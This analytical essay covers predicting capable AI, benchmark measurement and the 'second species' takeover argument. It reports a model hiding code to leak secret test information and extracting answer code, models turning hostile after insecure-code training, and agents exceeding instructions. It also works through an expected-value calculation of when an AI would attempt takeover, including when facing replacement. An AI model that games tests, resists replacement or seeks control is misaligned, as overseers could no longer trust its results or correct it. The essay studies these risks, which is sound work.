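As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". We become less sure of the exact actions because always predicting them would require matching the agent's ability. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move.

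Arbital illustrates the second half with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed.

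A reader's comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations by hand. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The limit here is time rather than logic, and it disappears for anyone who can run the program. It also disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can surprise a careful adult because people already know the best play.

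These predictions depend on knowing what the player wants. If there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody has bribed the 400-point favourite to lose every game, the favourite's expected score falls from 0.91 to about 0.73. Making the player stronger hardly helps, because even an unbeatable player would have an expected score of only 0.8. Doubt about an agent's goal therefore limits how confident we can be in the outcome, however skilled the agent is. Deep Blue's programmers had no such doubt because they had written its goal into the program.

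We can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes carry something and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the machine is for. Similarly, energy is useful for almost any purpose, so we can expect a capable agent to gather it. This prediction is much less specific than naming the winner of a chess match, but a chimpanzee could not make it.

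### Concepts that nobody has yet

A missing concept can make a forecast wrong even when the reasoning is good. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it hot for longer. The sun has shone for about 4.6 billion years, powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about in 1862. Thomson allowed for energy sources "now unknown to us", but knowing that he might lack a concept did not help him find it.

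The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no concept is permanently beyond human understanding. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks there is a similar threshold for minds. A mind that can invent and criticise explanations of anything can in principle understand whatever any other mind understands. In his view, humans have crossed this threshold, chimpanzees have not, and there is no higher one for AI to cross. A machine might think faster or consider more at once, but people could use computers to make up for both.

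The result about computers is mathematical, but extending it to human understanding is a conjecture. Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is about what people can understand "in principle", given as much time as they need. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. Players came to understand the move by studying it afterwards, but Lee had already lost the game by then, so their explanation came too late to serve as a forecast.

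Deutsch would accept this. He holds that nobody can foresee the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could predict the next century's discoveries would already have made them, and the same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's moves. His argument counts against the idea that machines could understand things humans never will, as humans understand physics and chimpanzees cannot. But it does little to help anyone predict next year's discoveries, whether people or machines make them.

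General theories let people identify things that no agent can do, however intelligent, and chimpanzees have no such theories. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball machine. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by roughly 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict its path for more than 12 bounces.

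An agent may still achieve a goal in a world it can't forecast if it can watch what happens and correct as it goes. A pinball player, for example, can use the flippers to keep the ball in play without knowing where it will be 12 bounces later.

### Builders who are surprised

AI developers design, train and test their systems, and they can run a new one thousands of times before releasing it. Chimpanzees had no such access to humans. This difference is critical for the argument from animals, because the animals' ignorance was partly due to that lack of access. A developer can run the program instead of doing the six years of calculation by hand.

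Developers choose how to train a model but do not fully know what the training will produce. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team had not expected. In 1993 Vernor Vinge imagined researchers being similarly surprised by the arrival of superhuman intelligence and protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

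Tests also give misleading results when testers misjudge what a system is trying to do. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that measures AI abilities, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

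This behaviour fits Vingean uncertainty closely. If the testers had assumed that the model would seek a high score by any means, they could have predicted the outcome without predicting the particular tricks. They wanted to measure how well it solved the tasks as set, so the cheating made the measurement less reliable. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the testers discard those runs. METR reports that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating.

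### Measuring how long a task AI can do

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate changed with the time the tasks took people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

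METR (2026) revised the measurements in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. It put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320. GPT-5 had previously scored 138 minutes, so changing the tasks alone raised its measured horizon by 55 per cent.

The forecast also depends on the period used to measure the trend. In the revised data, the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. After a year of growth, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would reach about 19 hours at the slower rate and about 92 hours at the faster one.

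The measure is least reliable for the most capable models. To locate a model's limit, testers need both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but that the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from five to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

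In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. Once a model completes almost all of the tasks, estimating its horizon is mostly guesswork, and small choices in the analysis become important. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones.

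METR switched to a harder set of test tasks in November 2026. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

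Critics have long argued that success on neat software tasks is little evidence of how well models would do ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that models never deal with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also considers the sample of people timed on the tasks small and biased.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons inferred from general test scores with those based on employees' real tasks, using an 80 per cent success rate. He puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference is because an expert in the relevant code works much faster than the general programmers whose times METR uses. METR thought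 this might account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Agents' performance on real work has still improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The odds of success nearly tripled over those seven months, whereas the odds on ARC-AGI-3 tripled roughly every month. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models. Any one of these figures would be a poor basis for forecasting the others.

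### What the forecasters expected

Experts have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated progress on several other tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

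Forecasting errors that always go in the same direction are weak evidence that the future is unpredictable. If a weather forecaster is always two degrees too low, listeners can add two degrees. But AI forecasts err in both directions. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI could do. Experts can underestimate AI's test scores while other people overestimate what those scores mean for office work.

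It is also hard to tell whose longer-range forecasts are reliable, because the field has no resolved forecasts to judge them by. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. They also describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Its median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time needed to put machines to use, but the survey's questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. The wording of such questions can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

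A report in November 2026 showed how quickly forecasts can still change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. They concluded that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their plausible range as 1.3 to three times, and their estimate of AI's contribution to the speed-up as about 80 per cent. In casual polls, Anthropic staff had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

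Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027 in response to the new evidence. Christiano, who had once thought a slow takeoff more likely, said there was a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months.

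Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, replied that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already described the acceleration in public. If he is right, the forecasters had the information and gave it too little weight. But outsiders had good reason to be cautious about companies' accounts of their own success, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) only partly removes that reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Full access reduced METR's uncertainty but left much of it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Their view of what might slow progress changed several times during the visit.

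### Poor instruments or a limit in principle

Most of these failures have ordinary causes, such as too few hard tasks, reliance on estimates of how long tasks take people, ambiguous questions and secret data, and better measurement helps with them. When METR doubled its number of long tasks in January, the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. If AI were unpredictable in the way Vinge meant, adding tasks should not have made such a difference. These systems are also still worse than people at much of the work they do, so trouble measuring them can't show that a superintelligence would be beyond understanding.

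Some of the difficulty will be harder to remove. Timing a person on a six-month task takes six months. If horizons double every four months, AI's horizon will have grown nearly threefold before the testers have their first result. They can estimate the times instead, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but then their forecasts will depend on those estimates. People also have to grade work that needs judgement, and they may struggle to grade research better than their own.

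Longer tests would not settle what an AI system is trying to achieve. A model that has learned to solve problems and one that has learned to satisfy the scorer can get the same score until a problem allows cheating. A spectator who misjudges a strong chess player's rating by 200 points will usually still predict the winner. But if he is wrong about whether the player wants to win, a more accurate rating will only make him more confident in the wrong result.

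## The argument that AI would be a second dominant species

A machine's goals matter more as it becomes better at achieving them. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, combined concerns about machines' abilities and goals in what he called the "second species" argument. Humans have more control over the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. In Ngo's argument, AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that keep people in control. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

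Ngo thought this summary relied on vague concepts, so he divided it into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, so they will aim for outcomes that people don't want, at the expense of what people do want.
4. Developing such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

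He claimed there is a significant chance that all four will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

### Which premises the human case supports

The rise of humans shows that one species can become far more capable than its closest relatives, but not that anything could surpass humans by a similar margin or that engineers could build it. The evidence for Ngo's first premise, the one he is most confident of, therefore has to come mostly from AI itself.

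The precedent bears most directly on the fourth premise, because humans did gain control over the future of other animals. But intelligence and control seem only loosely linked, since culture was important to humans' rise and chimpanzees do not dominate leopards. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) adds that calculators outperform people at arithmetic without dominating them. Humans can also influence the rise of AI in ways that chimpanzees could not influence the rise of humans. Ngo says the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly those systems are constrained, and how well humans cooperate.

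The human case supports the second premise much less. Ngo points out that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. Our ancestors had both, so we can't learn from human history what great intelligence does without that drive. Ngo's reasons for the premise come from machine learning. Many training environments reward a system for pursuing goals, and a goal learned on small tasks may sometimes generalise to a larger scale. For example, an AI that learns to keep one factory supplied might develop the goal of maintaining the supply of everything the factory depends on.

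The human case offers two precedents for the third premise. The first is the fate of other animals, which tells us little because animals never had any influence over human goals, whereas developers choose how to train an AI. The second is the relation between natural selection and humans, which is closer to the relation between developers and AI. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But developers can at least try to detect and correct such a mismatch, and natural selection had no way to do so. Ngo relies mainly on the complexity of human desires and the inadequacy of existing tools for shaping what AIs want.

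Ngo is most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, third and second, taking each as conditional on those before it in the list. He gives no percentages, but someone who assigned 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent in that order would give the whole argument a probability of about 30 per cent. Lowering the second premise from 60 to 30 per cent would reduce the total to 15. Most of the doubt in this example comes from the two premises about motive, for which the human precedent is weakest. Ngo accepts that he may have treated AI too much like a person when discussing its goals, though he thinks it is very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

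### Gorillas, sparrows and aliens

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow.

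Russell's version also distinguishes survival from control. Just over a thousand mountain gorillas remain, and their numbers have grown in recent decades because people guard them. A species can lose control of its future and still do fairly well as long as the more powerful species wants it to, though people might not accept that position for themselves.

AI developers are building AI on purpose, whereas gorillas' ancestors did not set out to produce humans. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable that includes this intent. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and protect them from the cat, so they look for an egg to raise. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and leave. Bostrom doesn't give the ending. Unlike the gorilla comparison, the fable includes a hoped-for benefit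 and a question of timing, because the sparrows can't practise taming an owl until they have one. But owls hunt small animals by nature, so in the fable Bostrom assumes the dangerous motive that Ngo has to argue for.

Russell has also compared AI to aliens who, in Ngo's retelling, send a message that they will land sometime in the next century. People might doubt the message or doubt that the aliens are hostile, but they should still put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo warns against taking this reasoning too far. If the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent, he thinks, the arguments for it would probably contain some basic confusion that researchers would need to clear up before they could start useful safety work.

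In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, argues that people would do best to merge with machines, because two species that both want to be dominant will have conflict if only one can be. He says a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. His argument depends on AI wanting dominance.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2024 essay that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He adds that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans". He calls this short argument "very far from airtight" but likes it as an intuition pump, an example that makes a worry vivid without proving it. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

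His caution is justified, because he already assumes that AGIs will be more powerful than people, which is much of what Ngo tries to establish. He also leaves their motives open. The argument is then only that being at the mercy of a mind whose wishes we don't know is frightening, which is reasonable but doesn't indicate how likely people are to end up there. Carlsmith also notes that, unlike in the alien version, people get to build these aliens.

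Carlsmith also regrets how much the picture of conflict leaves out. He describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who dived every day to visit a wild octopus until she would ride on his hand, and he wishes there were more room for that kind of curiosity about new minds. He admits that Foster had little to fear from the octopus, whereas people would be the weaker side in an encounter with superintelligence.

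### Conquest without greater intelligence

In the early sixteenth century small groups of Europeans took power over much larger societies whose members were just as intelligent as they were. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, compares three cases:

| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Epidemic or internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Both |
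| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Both |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports and empires around the Indian Ocean | No plague or civil war, but he exploited local conflicts |

Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors on his side, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish made up at most about 1 per cent of this army. Afterwards they broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. Pizarro met the Inca emperor on a promise of peace, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. His men later ruled through puppet emperors while they put down rebellions.

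Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, thinks that better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better. He guesses that the conquerors were also more skilled at strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had practised on earlier targets such as the Canary Islands and the African coast. He infers that a small force can sometimes take over large parts of the world with few resources, little local knowledge and only a modest advantage.

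Several readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, including the emperor who took power after the Spanish fled the capital in 1520. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence against the objection is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso wanted strategic ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the trade route through the Red Sea open to his rivals.

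Kokotajlo also argues that he hasn't cherry-picked these successes, because the conquerors had few failures. In one of those failures, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led the force sent to arrest Cortés in Mexico, marched inland in Florida with about 300 men, of whom only four survived.

Even with these qualifications, the conquests make Ngo's fourth premise easier to believe. An AI might need only a moderate advantage over people, smaller than the one people have over chimpanzees, if society is divided and the AI has something to offer one side. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a conflict between people and other people with AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. In his scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and its leaders come to depend on them so heavily that the advisers are the real rulers.

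The same cases, like the British conquest of Tasmania, weaken the link between intelligence and power that the species comparison relies on. The conquerors had advantages other than intelligence, and a very clever machine could lack them. The conquests also aren't evidence of what an AI would want. Cortés, for example, went to Mexico already intending to conquer it, and he destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat.

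### Living beside a stronger species

Species with unequal power often coexist without one conquering the other. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, though they would be easy prey. Researchers found that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of their attempts among the monkeys and 25 per cent elsewhere, perhaps because the herd drives rodents into the open. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism, but it is less clear what the monkeys gain from this one. The wolves may also hold back because the monkeys defend their young. When one wolf seized an infant, the adults forced the wolf to drop it, chased the wolf off and stopped it from coming back.

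Honeybees have no comparable power over humans. People could probably wipe them out but take care of them instead, because bees make honey and pollinate crops. An AI could have similar reasons to look after people, who now build its chips and run its power stations. This kind of protection lasts only as long as the service is useful. Armies bred and trained pigeons to carry messages until radio did the job better, and in 1957 the US Army closed its pigeon service and disposed of the birds.

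Humans have little to do with most other species, such as jellyfish and plankton. The large land mammals that competed with people for food and land fared much worse. Displacement would be rare if we counted every pair of species, but that is weak evidence that AI is unlikely to displace people, because the count includes a vast number of species that never competed with humans. Humans would be in a similar position to the large mammals if AI systems had large projects that needed the same land, energy and materials as people. Data centres already compete with other users for electricity.

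An optimist could also argue that greater ability makes peaceful options cheaper along with violent ones. An AI that could defeat people could also find energy elsewhere or trade with them. A small calculation shows when this would be enough. Let *W* be the value the AI places on taking control, *S* the value of its present position and *F* the value of trying and failing. An attempt is worthwhile only if the probability of success is greater than

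(*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

If control is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and its present position is worth 70, it should try to take control only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. If its developers plan to replace it next month, its present position might be worth only 10, and any chance above 10 per cent would be enough. Greater ability makes an attempt more attractive by raising the probability of success. But it could also raise *S*, the value of the AI's present position, because a more able AI can do more with what it already has, so ability alone doesn't determine which option is better.

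Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the related point that many older arguments for AI risk assume the AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. In the example above, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of success would hold back only if its present position were worth at least 99, so it hardly matters how satisfied it is. At 50 per cent, its satisfaction and its attitude to risk matter a great deal. Cortés took a gamble that most commanders would have refused, and he nearly lost when his men had to fight their way out of Tenochtitlan at night. The chimpanzee comparison encourages people to assume that takeover would be easy, because humans defeat chimpanzees with almost no risk to themselves.

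Mutualism is a better answer to the fear of extinction than to the fear of losing control. Beekeepers decide where the hives stand and how much honey to take. People in the same position as the bees might be comfortable, but Ngo's fourth premise would still be true.

### A mind from a different process

AI also differs from a rival species in its origin. People build it and teach it from human writing, and don't breed it to survive in the wild. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that this origin is a reason for caution. Because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, he writes, people cannot assume it will follow human principles by default or extend them to new situations as a human would.

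AI developers do decide what to reward, and dog breeding shows how much such choices can achieve. Over thousands of years, people turned descendants of wolves into animals that mostly like human company by choosing which ones to keep. But dog breeders always understood their work better than the dogs did, and they could remove an aggressive animal from the line. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times using enormous computing power, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. He says the results of OpenAI's largest training runs become harder to interpret as the systems improve. Developers influence the goals of AI far more than any animal influenced human goals, but they don't control those goals the way an engineer controls the shape of a bridge.

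Training on human writing is another reason to expect AI to be less foreign than an alien. A language model is trained on text about promises, mercy and shame, and developers can encourage it to imitate the better parts. Pachocki considers this approach useful but fragile. A model that starts with broadly good thoughts may learn, after enough training to achieve very hard objectives, to twist those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. People do this too, so it wouldn't be evidence of an alien mind, but it would show that a model, like a person, can know about human values without acting on them.

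Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty of judging such minds with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska, talking to them and petting them. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AIs to be the reverse, AIs in human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. He doesn't conclude that they will have no inner life. An AI could be dangerous and still deserve moral concern as a fellow creature, just as an enemy soldier can.

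The difference that Vinge noticed, that AI has no evolutionary history of deadly competition, seems more reassuring. A common reply is that a system has to keep running to achieve almost any goal, so it could resist shutdown without valuing its own existence. Whether it would depends on how long its goals last. An AI that only wants to finish a report by five o'clock has little reason to care whether it exists tomorrow, so the reply works only if Ngo's second premise is right. AI systems might also face a different form of competition, because companies keep and copy the ones that sell. That could favour persistent, resourceful agents, but it could just as easily favour obedient ones, since customers don't want software that defies them.

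Developers also reward obedience directly, often by having another AI check a model's behaviour against written principles and rewarding the model accordingly. Pachocki says this works very well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covers. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions, though in at least one case they still respected some of the limits their developers had taught them. These incidents are weak evidence for a species with its own ambitions, because an agent can break rules while pursuing a task that people gave it. They are better evidence for Pachocki's narrower claim that AI may not generalise from rules as people expect.

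If AI's different origin means that people can't assume it will share human kindness, they also can't assume it will share human greed or the wish to rule. Someone who calls AI an alien mind therefore needs evidence from training, not the example of human conquest, to argue that it will seek power. Pachocki does not draw out this consequence, but he does try to provide such evidence, and he concludes that no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

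### Rival owners and the off switch

AI systems belong to competing companies and governments, whereas humans never belonged to chimpanzees. None of these owners wants a rival's AI to take over, and they could use their own systems to watch for attempts. Pachocki similarly calls for powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents.

Competition could also help an AI gain power. The Aztecs' enemies joined Cortés because they expected to benefit, and a company that fears falling behind has a similar reason to let its AI make more decisions. The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to stop him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru. Kokotajlo therefore expects that rival AIs could take over while competing with each other. His examples only partly support this, because the Spanish shared a language, a religion and a king, while AIs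 built by rival companies might share nothing that would make them side with each other against people.

Most people could lose control of their future even if AI has no wishes of its own and only obeys its owners. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on the threat, argues that a small group could use AI to seize a country in much the same way as a misaligned AI might. It treats this as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Comparing AI to a second species makes such a coup easy to overlook because it puts all humans on one side.

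AI also depends on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts, whereas no animal could have cut off humanity's food supply. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never flicked the off switch to humanity, though they had reason to. He answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. The comparison understates the human advantage, since data centres have actual switches and people know where they are. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and be willing to lose whatever the AI was doing for them.

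Dependence on people is also less of an obstacle to an AI that can get them to help it. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to work with people by bargaining with them, tricking them or blackmailing them. Cortés needed Mexican food, shelter and soldiers throughout his campaign, and he got them from people who thought they were using him. As long as machines can't run power stations and chip factories alone, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. But it could still rule through people in the meantime, and the protection this dependence gives people would weaken as robots took over the maintenance.

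### A species, a technology or an institution

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as something like a separate species, a highly autonomous entity that could become superintelligent. They class it instead with electricity and the internet. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people gained power through better tools rather than better brains and that AI can be another such tool. On this view, people can stay in control by limiting what each system can access and what it can do without approval, even if nobody can guarantee its values.

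Their argument is strongest against Ngo's second and fourth premises. An AI system doesn't acquire bank accounts or laboratories just by becoming more intelligent, because somebody has to give it access or fail to keep it out. Pachocki disagrees with them partly about how well people will guard that access. He thinks regarding AI as a tool will become misleading as agents pursue their own objectives and learn to break into all but the most secure computer systems.

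Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian article about Pachocki's essay, also criticizes the language of arrival. It argues that he presents a company's strategy almost as a law of nature, which distracts from who decided to speed AI up, who pays for it and who controls the infrastructure. The criticism is partly fair, because aliens would come whether or not anyone invited them, while OpenAI is one of the companies leading the race to build AI. But Pachocki says that people must make a conscious choice about how to proceed, and he calls for slowdowns. A dangerous system would also be just as dangerous regardless of which company was responsible for building it.

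In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) look for a position between seeing AI as a species and seeing it as a tool. Their gorilla is the AI, unnoticed in a room where people discuss policy, whereas Russell's gorillas stand for humans. They argue that lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they class AI as a product, a platform, infrastructure or a general-purpose technology. Each label brings its own rules, and the rules conflict. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and mapping how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves among the four. They also propose checks and balances, like those in a constitution, to stop any one actor from gaining too much power.

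Parra-Orlandoni and her coauthors call this a functional claim because it concerns what AI systems do in society and does not depend on whether they are conscious or count as persons. AI systems already screen job applicants, help decide who gets a loan and select much of the information people see. In the coauthors' account, earlier technologies differed because they mainly amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech.

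Their proposal doesn't depend on Ngo's second or third premise. A loan system with no goals beyond its narrow task can change who has power over whom if every bank relies on it. Ngo treats such structural changes as a separate risk. In 2020 he was reluctant to give that risk much weight because few people had investigated it in depth.

The contrast with earlier technologies is too sharp, however, because a bank that rejects an applicant through software is also an existing actor whose power a technology has amplified. Companies, which the proposal uses as a model, can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and the people who run them can go to prison. An AI system can do none of this, so calling it an actor might help its owner avoid blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want the opposite, since they complain that the law doesn't make clear who is responsible when AI makes the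 decisions in practice. The label "actor" fits best where the owner can no longer overrule the system or do without it. The software is still a tool for a bank that could switch back to human loan officers next week, but it becomes more like an actor once the bank has nobody left who can judge an application.

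## Whether AI spreads through the economy as electricity did

A bank that no longer has anyone to judge loan applications has reorganised itself around its software. Organisations have usually taken a long time to reorganise around new technologies. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if most of the economy can use it and it prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. The electric motor, a well-studied case, transformed industry but took decades to do so. Its history is therefore the main alternative to the rise of humans as a comparison for the arrival of advanced AI.

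### Factories built around one engine

People could buy electric light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David, reports that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. It adds that both measures took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent. David (1990) was writing for economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, which generates electric current.

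The explanation is that steam-powered factories were built around one large engine, which turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, so little changed. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out over one floor, with the machines in whatever order suited the work, and a foreman could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

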